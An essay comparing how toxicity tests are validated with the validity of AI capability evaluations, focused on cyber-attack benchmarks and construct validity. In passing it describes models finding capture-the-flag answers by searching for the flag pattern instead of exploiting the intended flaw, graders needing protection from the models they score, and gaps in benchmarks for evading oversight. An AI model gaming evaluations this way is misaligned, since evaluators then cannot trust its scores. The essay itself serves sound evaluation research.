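# Toxicology's relevance and reliability compared with the validity of AI capability evaluations

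## What makes a toxicity test valid, and what are the parts of an AI evaluation?

A toxicity test is a procedure for finding out whether a chemical can harm people, animals or the environment. Governments use the results to decide what warnings a product must carry and whether it can be sold, so they want evidence that a test works before they rely on it. Toxicologists call gathering this evidence validation, and since the 1990s they have developed agreed definitions, standard study designs and a system of peer review for it. The evidence has to show that the test is relevant, meaning that it measures or predicts the effect of interest, and reliable, meaning that it gives the same result when repeated, including in other laboratories.

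An AI capability evaluation is a procedure for judging what an AI model can do by giving it tasks and scoring the results. A cyber capability evaluation, for instance, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Developers and governments use the results to judge whether a model needs further safeguards. People concerned about the quality of these evaluations often borrow terms from psychology and education, where people usually ask whether a test has content, criterion and construct validity. It is not obvious how these terms correspond to relevance and reliability, or which parts of an AI evaluation correspond to which parts of a toxicity test. Matching the parts has to come first, because the criteria apply to some parts and not to others.

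### Validation, relevance and reliability

The standard text on validating toxicity tests is the *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance of New or Updated Test Methods* (Guidance Document 34, 2005). It was published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that issues guidelines for testing chemicals. The document grew out of a 1996 workshop in Solna, Sweden, whose participants agreed that a test needs a stated rationale, a detailed public protocol, evidence of reproducibility, a trial on chemicals with known effects, and data open to expert review.

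The OECD defines validation as the process of establishing the reliability and relevance of a method for a defined purpose. Reliability is the extent to which a test gives reproducible results within and between laboratories over time, when everyone follows the same protocol. Relevance describes the relationship between the test and the effect in the species of concern, and whether the test is meaningful and useful for its purpose. The OECD treats accuracy, the agreement between test results and accepted reference values, as only one aspect of relevance, alongside regulatory need, usefulness and known limitations. A test could therefore match its reference values closely and still lack relevance if no regulator needed the information it provided.

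A test method is valid only for a defined purpose and "never valid in an absolute sense", in the OECD's phrase. A quick screen that sorts chemicals into those that need further study and those that can wait has to meet a lower standard than a test meant to replace an animal study. The OECD also distinguishes a *validated* method from a *valid* one. A method is validated once the studies of its relevance and reliability are complete, even if they show that it is not good enough for the proposed use. Good results do not oblige decision-makers to accept a method. *The role of validation in establishing the scientific credibility of predictive toxicology* (Patterson, Whelan and Worth, 2021) points out that economic, political and psychological factors also affect whether they do.

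These definitions are twenty-one years old, and the OECD is revising the document. According to Harrill's *International harmonization of test method validation* (2025), the project began in 2023, partly because toxicologists now combine tests and computer models in ways that were rare in 2005. ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods and defined approaches* (2026), a session outline from the European toxicology society's congress, gives 2027 as the expected completion date. The US EPA (2024) listed defining how to assess relevance "beyond accuracy" among the priorities for the revision. Toxicologists therefore agree on a broad definition of relevance but are still working out how to assess the parts of it that a percentage of correct answers does not measure.

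### From cells to a hazard class

KeratinoSens is a laboratory test for skin sensitisers, substances that lead to an allergic response after skin contact. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/735* (European Commission, 2017) contains the full method, in a text equivalent to the 2015 OECD guideline. Sensitisation involves four main events. First, the substance binds to proteins in the skin. Second, skin cells called keratinocytes react with inflammation and switch on certain protective genes. Third, dendritic cells, which alert the immune system, become active. Fourth, T-cells, a type of immune cell, multiply. KeratinoSens addresses only the second event. Older tests looked for the allergy or its precursors in guinea pigs and mice, and the mouse test, the local lymph node assay, indirectly measures the fourth event.

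Its test system is a line of human keratinocytes with an added gene for luciferase, an enzyme that produces light. Many sensitisers react with a sensor protein in the cell, Keap1, which then releases another protein, Nrf2. Nrf2 activates genes controlled by a particular DNA sequence, and the developers put the luciferase gene under the control of that same sequence. A chemical that triggers this pathway therefore makes the cells produce more luciferase, and they give off more light once a technician adds the enzyme's fuel.

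The protocol specifies how to make the measurement. A technician puts 10,000 cells in each well of a plate, waits a day, and adds the chemical at twelve concentrations, from just under 1 to 2,000 micromolar. After 48 hours, an instrument measures the light from the cells, and a parallel set is used to check how many survived. Each run also includes wells with solvent alone and wells with cinnamic aldehyde, a known sensitiser. If readings from the solvent wells vary too much, the laboratory discards the results. It runs the test at least twice, on different days and with freshly harvested cells, and adds a third run if the first two disagree.

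The test's reading is how much brighter the cells became and at what concentration the rise began. The prediction model, a rule fixed in advance, turns that reading into a verdict on the chemical. In KeratinoSens, the verdict is "positive" if the light rises more than 1.5-fold over the solvent wells at a low enough concentration, with most of the cells alive and a visible relation between dose and response. These conditions must hold in two repetitions. Otherwise the result is negative, except that a lack of response counts as inconclusive if solubility kept the laboratory from testing the chemical at a high enough concentration. A positive result supports placing the chemical in Category 1, the class for skin sensitisers in the United Nations labelling system, but the test cannot separate strong sensitisers from weaker ones within that class.

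Reference chemicals and the ring trial were part of the study that came before routine use. Reference chemicals are substances whose effect is already well established, here mostly from animal tests that agreed with one another. In a ring trial, several laboratories test the same substances with the same protocol. Givaudan, the fragrance company that developed KeratinoSens, organised the study. A panel of outside scientists reviewed the results in the *ESAC Working Group Peer Review Consensus Report* (2012) for ECVAM, the European Union's centre for validating alternatives to animal tests. In one laboratory, 12 of 14 chemicals got the same verdict in three successive experiments. In the ring trial, Givaudan's laboratory and four laboratories new to the test tested 21 chemicals, and their verdicts agreed for 85.7 to 90.5 percent of them.

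The panel was less happy with the evidence on accuracy. Givaudan had reported that the test classified 78 percent of 113 chemicals correctly, but 67 of those chemicals had already been used to develop and refine the test. On the new chemicals alone, it classified 69 percent correctly. That figure was also unreliable, because only three of the new chemicals were non-sensitisers, so the panel asked for data on more of them and Givaudan supplied 80. The Commission's text later put accuracy at 77 percent (155 of 201 chemicals), measured against the mouse test. The reviewers also noticed that the laboratories had received one set of rules for discarding faulty runs, but that Givaudan had found those rules too strict and used a different set to analyse the data.

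KeratinoSens identified all 6 extreme sensitisers but missed 11 of 27 weak ones. Givaudan had proposed it as a stand-alone test for classification, but the panel concluded that a negative result could not rule out sensitisation. The Commission tells users to combine the test with other information, though it allows that a positive result may be enough by itself under some regulatory frameworks. The same data therefore supported one use of the test but not another, which is what "for a defined purpose" means in practice.

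KeratinoSens is now one of five methods in the OECD's *Test No. 442D* that address the same event in skin cells. The July 2026 update, which Slankster-Schmierer (2026) describes in *OECD Releases 2026 Test Guideline Updates*, added two of them. The OECD has also published performance standards that the developer of a similar test can use to check it without repeating the whole validation.

### From tasks to a decision

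A cyber evaluation can be divided into similar parts. It starts with a **model**, a trained network that takes in text and produces text, and a set of **tasks**. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, they cover skills such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), attacking websites, cryptography and finding vulnerabilities. AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out an attack from first access to the end. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of them, a corporate network where the attack takes 32 steps and an industrial control system where it takes 7.

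A model alone cannot attack a network, since it only produces text. The **scaffold** is the software around it that gives it tools, manages its memory and turns its outputs into actions such as running a command. The **elicitation** settings are the prompts, number of attempts and computing budget with which the evaluator tries to get the model's best performance. Budgets are usually measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Both the scaffold and the settings take many details to specify. For example, *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a paper on training cyber models, ran the 1,507 tasks of CyberGym, a public benchmark, with a numbered version of the scaffold Claude Code, no fixed limit on turns, a memory of 262,144 tokens and automatic compression of that memory at 90 percent full. The paper used this set-up for its own models and other open ones. For closed models it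 used the developers' reported scores, so differences between the two groups may partly be due to differences in set-up.

Small changes in these settings can greatly affect the result. AISI found that performance on its ranges kept rising as it let models use more computation, with no plateau. Longer tasks also need far larger budgets. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, a task that takes a human expert a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour's task takes millions and a week's task billions. An agent may therefore fail only because its budget ran out. Similarly, a chemical may not dissolve well enough for a proper test, and the KeratinoSens rules then call for no verdict. An AI evaluation lacks such a rule if it scores every unsuccessful run as a failure, including those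 that ran out of budget.

The **grader** is the person, program or AI model that scores each attempt. Graders need protection from the models they score. In *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, a separate judge scores the agents' work and keeps the reference solution and part of the tests private.

The evaluator calculates a **reported score** from the grader's marks. The simplest is a pass rate. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 percent and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, according to Digital Watch. Another is the time horizon, which AISI defines as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 80 percent reliability. These scores depend as much on the evaluation as on the model. AISI used a simple scaffold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens for its time horizons, and it reports that without the cap the models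 succeeded so often that it could not calculate one. Even with the cap, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview had nearly perfect records on the longest tasks in the suite, which put them at the limit of what it could measure. The ranges did not stay hard for long either, as a later version of Mythos completed all of them, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

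The last part is the **decision**. A developer or regulator may have set a capability threshold, a level of capability at which further safeguards apply, and someone has to judge whether the AI model has reached it. In KeratinoSens, the prediction model fixes the rule for the corresponding step before testing begins. A pass rate of 71.4 percent comes with no such rule, so whoever makes the judgement needs a separate argument for whether it means "dangerous", "not yet dangerous" or "too close to tell".

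### Three kinds of validity

AI researchers often use three terms from psychological and educational testing when they ask whether an evaluation measures what it should. All three concern a *construct*, a property such as cyber-attack capability that testers cannot observe directly and must infer from results.

Content validity is the degree to which a test's tasks cover all the important parts of the construct. A suite made up entirely of cryptography puzzles would have poor content validity as a test of cyber-attack capability, however well written the puzzles were. AISI's narrow tasks cover several separate skills but not the work of chaining them into a long attack, which the ranges help to test.

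An evaluation has criterion validity if its scores match or predict an independent outcome, such as how much real attackers achieve with the model's help. The 77 percent agreement between KeratinoSens and the mouse test is evidence of criterion validity, although the mouse test is itself a stand-in for what happens in people, which the Commission warns it may not fully reflect.

Construct validity, the most demanding of the three, requires that theory and evidence together support reading a score as a measure of the construct. Good coverage and agreement with outside outcomes count towards it, as do an account of why a more capable model should score higher and evidence against rival explanations, such as the model having seen the answers during training.

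### Which part stands for which

Microsoft's white paper *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* already draws lessons for AI testing from older fields. It starts from eight case studies by independent academic and industry experts, surveys joint initiatives in evaluation science and ends with recommendations to policymakers. Microsoft builds and sells AI systems, so it has a stake in any rules on how to test them, and the recommendations warrant more caution than the case studies. General lessons from other fields also don't settle which terms in toxicology match which terms in AI evaluation.

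No published source appears to match toxicology's terms to those of AI evaluation one by one. The definitions in the left-hand column below come from the OECD, but the pairings are proposals, and several may fail on closer inspection.

| In toxicology | In AI evaluation | How good the match looks |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | AI model | Good: each is the item tested |
| Test method | Evaluation, including its rule for interpreting scores | Good |
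| Cells and measured effect | Tasks and what the grader checks | Fair |
| Protocol | Fixed task versions, scaffold and elicitation settings | Fair: the best settings may differ by model |
| Reading (increase in light) | Score (pass rate, time horizon) | Good |
| Prediction model | Rule from score to capability threshold | Weak where nobody fixed a rule in advance |
| Hazard class | Judgement that a model has or has not reached the threshold | Fair |
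| Reference chemical | Reference model, kept unchanged and well characterised | Uncertain |
| Ring trial | Several evaluators testing the same model in the same way | Good in principle |
| Relevance | Content, criterion and construct validity | Partial: relevance also includes usefulness to a regulator |
| Reliability | Consistency across runs and between evaluators | Good |
| Solvent, at best | Scaffold | Poor |

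The first two rows matter most because they show that validation applies to a test and its use, not to the items tested. Toxicologists validated KeratinoSens for a stated use, and cinnamic aldehyde was one of the substances they used to do it. Similarly, a validation study of an AI evaluation would examine the evaluation and how someone uses its scores. A developer's long list of results for a new model tells readers something about the model if the evaluations work, but the list is not evidence that they do. Once validated, an AI evaluation could be used on new models, just as a laboratory does not have to validate KeratinoSens again for every new chemical. But the laboratory may rely on KeratinoSens only within its applicability domain, the range of substances for which the validation holds, and a new AI model may well fall outside the range on which anybody has checked an evaluation.

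The scaffold is hard to classify because its role depends on the question. If the question is what a model could do in the hands of a skilled attacker, the scaffold looks like laboratory equipment, and the evaluator should choose one that brings out what each model can do. If the question is what a finished product can do, the scaffold is part of the item tested. *FrontierCS 2* combined each of 12 models with a single scaffold, and the best pair, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, passed 58 percent of its runs. That design can't separate Opus's contribution to the result from Claude Code's. The leading pair also changed with the amount of money allowed per run. In its work on computing budgets, AISI acknowledges that it too could not precisely separate the contribution of scaffold design from that of the model. It did find that models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they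 used a larger budget, so at least some of that ability seems to lie in the model.

Toxicologists have a milder version of this problem with solvents. A chemical has to dissolve before it can reach the cells, and the solvent may affect the cells too. Toxicologists therefore include wells with solvent but no chemical, which show what the solvent does by itself. A scaffold does nothing without a model, so evaluators can't run the same control. They can instead run several models in each of several scaffolds and check whether the ranking of the models holds, but this requires a full set of runs for every pair of model and scaffold.

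## Is the relevance of a toxicity test the same as construct validity?

The relevance of a toxicity test is only partly the same as construct validity. The OECD's definition of relevance combines several questions that psychologists keep apart, and toxicologists sometimes let a good answer to one make up for a poor answer to another. Construct validity requires both a theory of the property the test is supposed to measure and results that fit the theory. AI researchers who want to show construct validity therefore have to do work that the developer of a toxicity test can sometimes skip.

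### Four parts of relevance

Patterson and colleagues divide relevance into the biological relevance of the test system and its ability to predict the toxic effect. The OECD's definition also requires a test to be useful for a stated purpose, and any claim of relevance holds only for some range of chemicals. Relevance therefore has four parts: mechanism, predictive capacity, usefulness and range of application.

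Mechanism concerns whether the test responds to a chemical for the same reason that the chemical harms people. This corresponds to the theoretical side of construct validity, while predictive capacity corresponds to criterion validity. The range of application raises the same question as a claim that an AI evaluation will work on models and tasks that nobody has tried yet. Usefulness is the hardest to place, because psychologists disagree about whether a test's use has anything to do with its validity.

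No part of relevance corresponds to content validity alone. The nearest equivalent is how much of the biological process a test covers, which belongs under mechanism. These pairings, like those in the earlier table, are proposals.

### Networks, uses and causes

The idea of construct validity comes from *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). A committee of the American Psychological Association had spent four years working out what psychologists should investigate before they publish a test. It settled on four types of validity, which Cronbach and Meehl list as predictive, concurrent, content and construct. Predictive and concurrent validity are both forms of criterion validity. Construct validity was meant for qualities such as personality, which nobody can check directly.

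Cronbach and Meehl proposed that such a quality gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a web of expected relations between the construct, other constructs and observable things. A network for cyber-attack capability might include the claims that this capability rises with programming skill, helps a model get through a simulated company network, and has little to do with knowledge of poetry. Each claim implies a prediction about test scores that could turn out to be false. Scores on two tests of cyber-attack capability should rise and fall together, which psychologists call convergent validity. They should be less closely related to scores on a poetry test, which is called discriminant validity.

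Samuel Messick took a broader view in 1989, which Michael Kane later refined. According to Freiesleben's *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), Messick treated construct validity as the basis for every interpretation of a score. On this unified view, psychologists ask whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a test's scores, rather than whether the test itself is valid. They also consider the ethical consequences of that use. Critics, including the psychologist Denny Borsboom, object that validity then covers so much that it is hard to say where it is established. Freiesleben adds that the unified view does little to help researchers work out what the construct is.

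Borsboom's own account, from 2004, is much simpler. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because temperature is real and changes in it make the mercury rise or fall, whatever the thermometer is used for.

KeratinoSens meets Borsboom's standard fairly well. Some chemicals can react with the sensor protein Keap1, whether or not anyone tests them, and this reaction makes the cells produce more light. Whether this reactivity also makes a chemical cause allergies is a separate question. It seems to do so for many sensitisers, but the test misses enough weak ones that other properties probably matter too.

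AI models are a harder case. Freiesleben doubts that anyone can yet show that a model has "reasoning" as an internal attribute, rather than behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers have found internal mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, but Freiesleben finds no robust link between these mechanisms and broad capabilities. The same doubt applies to cyber-attack capability, which may be a convenient name for many separate skills.

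Toxicologists side with Messick and Kane on usefulness. The OECD's statement that no test is valid in an absolute sense would make little sense on Borsboom's account, but it is almost a summary of Kane's. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out Kane's approach for machine learning in a short formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions, and I for the conclusion someone wants to draw. The scores support the conclusion only together with the assumptions. A researcher should state the conclusion, list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against each, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The reviewers of KeratinoSens did much the same when they rejected Givaudan's proposal for a stand-alone test.

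Freiesleben and Zezulka consider the two accounts compatible, since Borsboom defines validity while Kane explains how to establish it. The accounts seem compatible in toxicology too, because a regulator can care about how a test is used and still want to know what causes its readings.

### Pathways are not quite networks

Toxicologists have their own diagrams of expected relations, called *adverse outcome pathways*. Each shows a chain of events that begins when a chemical interacts with a molecule in the body, continues through changes in cells and tissues, and ends in harm to a person or a population. One of the best understood pathways is for skin sensitisation. It has four events, the first being the chemical's binding to skin proteins and the last the multiplication of T-cells. European rules on industrial chemicals and biocides call for companies to use non-animal tests that provide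 information on these events.

A pathway resembles a nomological network in that it gives toxicologists a reason to expect that light from a dish of cells is related to allergies. But a pathway's arrows stand for causes, while a network may contain only correlations. In that respect a pathway is closer to what Borsboom asks for. Scientists can also observe a pathway's events separately, using one test for protein binding and another for the activation of dendritic cells, whereas they can observe cyber-attack capability only through performance on tasks.

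The causal chain also makes a test with narrow coverage easier to defend. In *A framework for establishing scientific confidence in new approach methodologies* (2022), van der Zalm, Barroso and colleagues point out that a test does not have to cover every event in a pathway to be useful. KeratinoSens covers one of four. Narrow coverage is reasonable if each event helps cause the next, because evidence about one event is then also evidence about the final outcome. The parts of cyber-attack capability don't form such a chain. Skill at breaking codes does not cause skill at deceiving an employee, so a test of one provides little evidence about the other unless somebody has shown that the two are correlated. Content validity therefore matters more in AI evaluation than its equivalent does in toxicology.

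Pathways are also less helpful for deciding what a test should *not* respond to. Toxicologists deal with this in the protocol. For example, KeratinoSens requires most of the cells to be alive at the concentration that produces the extra light, which helps rule out readings that are only a side effect of poisoning the cells. This is similar to checking discriminant validity, although toxicologists don't use the term.

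### Accepting a test with little theory

Relevance differs most clearly from construct validity when toxicologists have good data but a poor understanding of the biology, or the reverse. Patterson and colleagues distinguish evidence based on data from evidence based on knowledge of mechanisms. Ideally a validation uses both, but they hold that each can partly compensate for the other. For long-term effects and effects passed down through generations, they say, there may be enough animal data but relatively little understanding of the mechanisms. A developer could still show that a new test agreed with the animal results.

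According to van der Zalm and colleagues, regulators have treated a test's predictive capacity as a key sign of its relevance for about twenty years. They usually measured it by agreement with animal tests, which they often assumed without evidence were reproducible and relevant to people. The rabbit test for eye irritation dates from 1944 and became an OECD guideline in 1981 without formal validation. A later review compared the structure of rabbit and human eyes and how chemicals injure them, and concluded that the rabbit test was not a valid standard for judging newer tests. The review shares several authors with the 2022 framework, whose lead author, van der Zalm, works for a PETA-affiliated group that promotes alternatives to animal testing. But the framework's other authors include officials from the OECD, the European Commission and several US agencies, so the criticism does not come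 only from campaigners.

Tests for developmental neurotoxicity (harm to the developing brain) show the opposite pattern. Animal data are scarce, and the rodent studies are relatively insensitive and miss some human mechanisms. Toxicologists therefore judge the cell-based tests mainly on how well they represent human biology and how carefully their developers have described them. One scheme scores each test on 15 criteria and assigns it to one of four readiness levels, and its developers have applied it to 17 tests. Patterson and colleagues say that nobody can really demonstrate the predictive capacity of these tests, and that toxicologists don't consider doing so necessary. The US EPA has since used a set of them as part of its case for waiving an animal study of one chemical.

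A toxicity test can be relevant because it predicts well, even if the theory behind it is weak, or because it has strong theory behind it, even if nobody has demonstrated that it predicts well. Good predictions with weak theory are not enough for construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl define it. A score that predicts some outcome for unknown reasons may have excellent criterion validity, but nobody has shown what it measures.

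Toxicology's standard looks lower partly because its target is visible, so it is largely wrong to call toxicologists lax. Doctors can recognise an allergic reaction without a theory of Keap1. Kane distinguishes observable attributes like this from theoretical constructs, and he accepts that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network behind them.

AI evaluators could try to get the same benefit by claiming less. An evaluator might say only that a model solved 70 percent of a set of tasks and would solve about the same share of further tasks from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka show that this kind of claim is justified if the tasks are independent of the model, they are a random sample from one source, and there are enough of them. No theory of capability is needed. But regulators rarely care about further tasks from the same source. They want to know whether a model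 could help somebody carry out a serious attack, and meeting these conditions doesn't justify a claim about that.

AI evaluators have little evidence on real attacks to compare scores with, which puts them in roughly the same position as toxicologists who study the developing brain. But those toxicologists can rely on a reasonably well established account of the biology, while AI evaluators have no comparable account of what makes a model good at attacking computers.

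### How benchmark developers define and defend their tests

Most developers of AI benchmarks say what they want to measure, but far fewer check that they have measured it. The best evidence is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 445 benchmarks for language models. The reviewers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an AI model cut them to 522 by removing papers that were clearly off the subject. Then 29 experts chose the final 445 and answered the same questions about each.

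| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with another benchmark of something similar | 35.2% |
| Compares results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

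Of the benchmarks that gave a definition, nearly half used one that other researchers dispute. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query, and 27 percent included tasks chosen because the data were easy to get. About a third included a comparison of their results with those of a similar benchmark, the minimum needed to test convergent validity.

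Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to developers. The first four are to define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, choose representative tasks, and acknowledge the limits of any reused data. Developers should also prepare for the possibility that models have seen the tasks in training, use statistics to compare models, study models' errors, and justify the claim of construct validity. Only the last recommendation comes close to requiring a theory, and even there Bean and colleagues ask for a clear rationale, not a full network.

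The review has some limits as evidence about dangerous capabilities. It left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those published in specialist venues, so it probably missed many serious cyber evaluations. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The exact percentages are less trustworthy than the general finding that developers define what they are measuring more often than they validate the measurement.

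### Do AI evaluations need a network?

Freiesleben argues that they do, at least if researchers want to keep using words like "reasoning". People who hear that a model reasons well will assume that it has the related abilities a person would have, and a benchmark score doesn't justify that assumption. Freiesleben proposes that researchers draw up the network before they write any test items. They would then build a benchmark for each narrow task in the network and check that its items are representative and that its scores agree with those from other benchmarks of the same task. If the benchmark stands in for a real-world ability, they would also check that its scores predict that ability. Next they would combine the narrow scores into a score for the capability and test whether that score relates to other capabilities as the network predicts.

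The example is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which groups narrow tasks under broad capabilities and those capabilities under one general factor. It implies that reasoning should correlate with working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Freiesleben cites studies in which language models do very well on reasoning and very badly on working memory. Either the benchmarks are faulty or the human theory doesn't fit language models, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would suspect the benchmarks first, since researchers have only begun to validate them properly.

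This is a good argument against careless use of the word "reasoning", but it is less clear how to apply it to cyber-attack capability. Psychologists have spent decades on theories of human reasoning, and there is no equivalent theory of what makes a good hacker. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that even in psychology, few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Freiesleben would reply that this work is easier for AI researchers, because they can give one model hundreds of tests at little cost.

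Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, made use of that advantage. Kearns, who was also the second author of the benchmark review, took the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks and looked for the capabilities behind them. The tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of multiple-choice problems that range from logical puzzles to spotting sarcasm. The starting point was a standard equation from psychology:

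x = Lf + e

For each model, x is the list of its scores on the 19 tasks, and f is a shorter list of its hidden capabilities, which psychologists call factors. L is a table of weights for how much each task depends on each capability, and e is the part of each score that the capabilities do not explain, such as the effect of a confusing question. A computer estimates L and f from the scores. If two tasks are meant to measure logical reasoning, both should have large weights on the same factor (convergent validity), and a task that measures something else should have a smaller weight on it (discriminant validity).

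The problem was discriminant validity. A single factor accounted for 72 percent of the variation the tasks shared, and 15 of the 19 tasks depended on it more than on any other factor. Larger models also scored higher on this factor. Kearns concluded that it was mostly a proxy for model size, and that earlier researchers who had found a "general ability" in language models had probably measured the same thing.

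Kearns then built a version of the equation in which size affects the capabilities and scores follow an S-shaped curve as capabilities improve. Three factors replaced the single dominant one, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variation. Kearns takes this as evidence that the dominant factor was an illusion created by size. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size produced almost the same split, at 41, 37 and 14 percent, so the change seems to come from the curve rather than the information about size. All three new factors still rose with size.

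The new version predicted scores somewhat better on the tasks that Kearns had held back, with the smaller error on 12 of the 19, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kearns does not claim that the factors cause the scores, so the results would not satisfy Borsboom. The data came from a public leaderboard of open models that stopped taking submissions in March 2025, so newer models could behave differently.

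The thesis is more convincing as a warning than as a solution. Scores on pairs of the 19 tasks had an average correlation of 0.64, and still 0.48 after Kearns adjusted for model size. If nearly all scores rise together, a high score on a cyber evaluation may show only that the model is good at most things. That is enough for some decisions, since such a model may well be good at hacking. It isn't enough if a developer has removed material on cyber attacks from the training data and wants to know whether this worked. The evaluator then needs a score that can fall while the others stay high.

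### What a set of cyber puzzles leaves out

Content validity is easier to check than the rest of construct validity, because it mostly requires listing the parts of the construct and counting the tasks that cover each one. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) did this for 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks. Its list came from the capabilities that could make a model dangerous on a large scale, as named in the Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. An AI model sorted the questions, and its capability labels agreed well but not perfectly with those of human experts on a sample of 597.

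Five of the questions tested autonomy, 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 31 tested offensive cyber capability. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

The six benchmarks behind these figures all consist of questions and answers, and most were written to test knowledge, common sense or social bias. Prandi and colleagues deliberately left out tests of coding, which may partly explain why they found nothing on AI research. They also left out the specialised and often confidential evaluations that outside organisations carry out for developers. The study, from August 2025, therefore shows that a developer can't rely on popular general benchmarks as evidence about loss of control, but it doesn't show that nobody tests for it.

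A large number of questions would not have meant good coverage either. More than 80 percent of capability labels went to "processing multiple modalities", the ability to handle images and sound as well as text. Most of the questions with that label only described a picture or diagram in words.

Cyber-attack capability is a more useful example because evaluators have tests made for it. Many use capture-the-flag puzzles, which come from hacking competitions. The solver gets a program or website with a deliberate flaw and has to exploit that flaw to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The Code's capability, as Prandi and colleagues describe it, includes finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits and assisting in attacks. A more detailed list might look like this, although security experts would no doubt divide it differently.

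| Part of cyber-attack capability | Does a typical set of puzzles cover it? |
|---|---|
| Choosing a target and learning about it | Hardly: the puzzle supplies the target |
| Finding a flaw | Yes, usually in a small program that is known to have one |
| Writing code that exploits the flaw | Yes |
| Deceiving people, for example to get a password | No |
| Moving from one computer to others on the network | Rarely |
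| Avoiding detection | No: usually nobody is defending the system |
| Planning a long attack and recovering from mistakes | Only a little |

The puzzles cover only two of the seven parts well, a kind of gap Freiesleben calls *construct underrepresentation*. How much this gap matters depends on how the parts combine, which a pass rate does not show. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that reporting any score assumes some theory of capability, usually an unstated one. Averaging scores assumes that all tasks are equally informative. Other theories treat capability as a set of separate skills and assume either that a task requires all of them or that any one is enough.

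A model may need every skill on the list to carry out an attack alone. Suppose an attack has six steps and a model succeeds at each one 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. Its average score on the steps is 90 percent, but its chance of completing the attack in one attempt is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. A model that can't do one of the steps would never complete the attack. But a skilled criminal using the model can supply the missing skills, so a model that only finds flaws could already be dangerous. The same puzzle scores would then be weak evidence about autonomous attacks but much better evidence about assistance. An evaluator has to say which of these the score is meant to measure before anyone can judge whether the puzzles cover enough.

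Puzzles can also reward knowledge unrelated to attacking computers. Flags often follow a standard pattern, such as a fixed word followed by text in curly brackets, and puzzle authors tend to hide them in similar places. A model that has learned these conventions could sometimes find the flag by searching for that pattern, without exploiting the intended flaw. It would score higher than an equally good attacker that had never seen such a puzzle. Real companies don't mark their secrets this way, so the higher score wouldn't show that the model was better at attacking them.

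Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such unrelated skills separately. An evaluator could repair the flaw in each puzzle, leave the flag where it was and run the model again. The repaired puzzles would serve as controls, much like the wells in KeratinoSens that contain solvent but no test chemical. If the model still found some of the flags, someone would have to read the record of what it did, because it might have guessed where to look or found a second flaw that the puzzle's author had missed.

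## What outside evidence can an AI evaluation be checked against?

Evaluators can check an AI evaluation against randomised trials with people, a model's performance on real work, the results of human experts and incident records. All of these are weaker than the accepted answer toxicologists usually have for each reference chemical. But toxicologists mostly get that answer from an animal test, and animal tests are wrong often enough to distort the apparent accuracy of any test compared with them.

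### Counting right and wrong answers

Toxicologists measure a test's predictive capacity by sorting chemicals into a four-cell table by test result and reference answer. *Reduced specificity for the local lymph node assay for lipophilic chemicals* (Natsch, Kleinstreuer and Asturiol, 2023) does this for the mouse test, the local lymph node assay (LLNA), using data from patch tests on people as the reference. Both kinds of data existed for 56 chemicals.

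| | Sensitiser in people | Non-sensitiser in people |
|---|---|---|
| Positive in the mouse test | 44 | 7 |
| Negative in the mouse test | 3 | 2 |

Sensitivity is the share of sensitisers that the test detects, here 44 of 47, or 94 percent. Specificity is the share of non-sensitisers that it correctly identifies, here 2 of 9, or 22 percent. Accuracy is the share of all chemicals that it classifies correctly, here 46 of 56, or 82 percent.

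The mouse test's accuracy of 82 percent is slightly lower than the 84 percent achieved by calling every chemical a sensitiser, because 47 of the 56 chemicals were sensitisers. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, corrects for this imbalance. It is 50 percent for always giving the same answer and 58 percent for the mouse test. The test's specificity is very uncertain because it depends on only the nine non-sensitisers, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2 to 60 percent.

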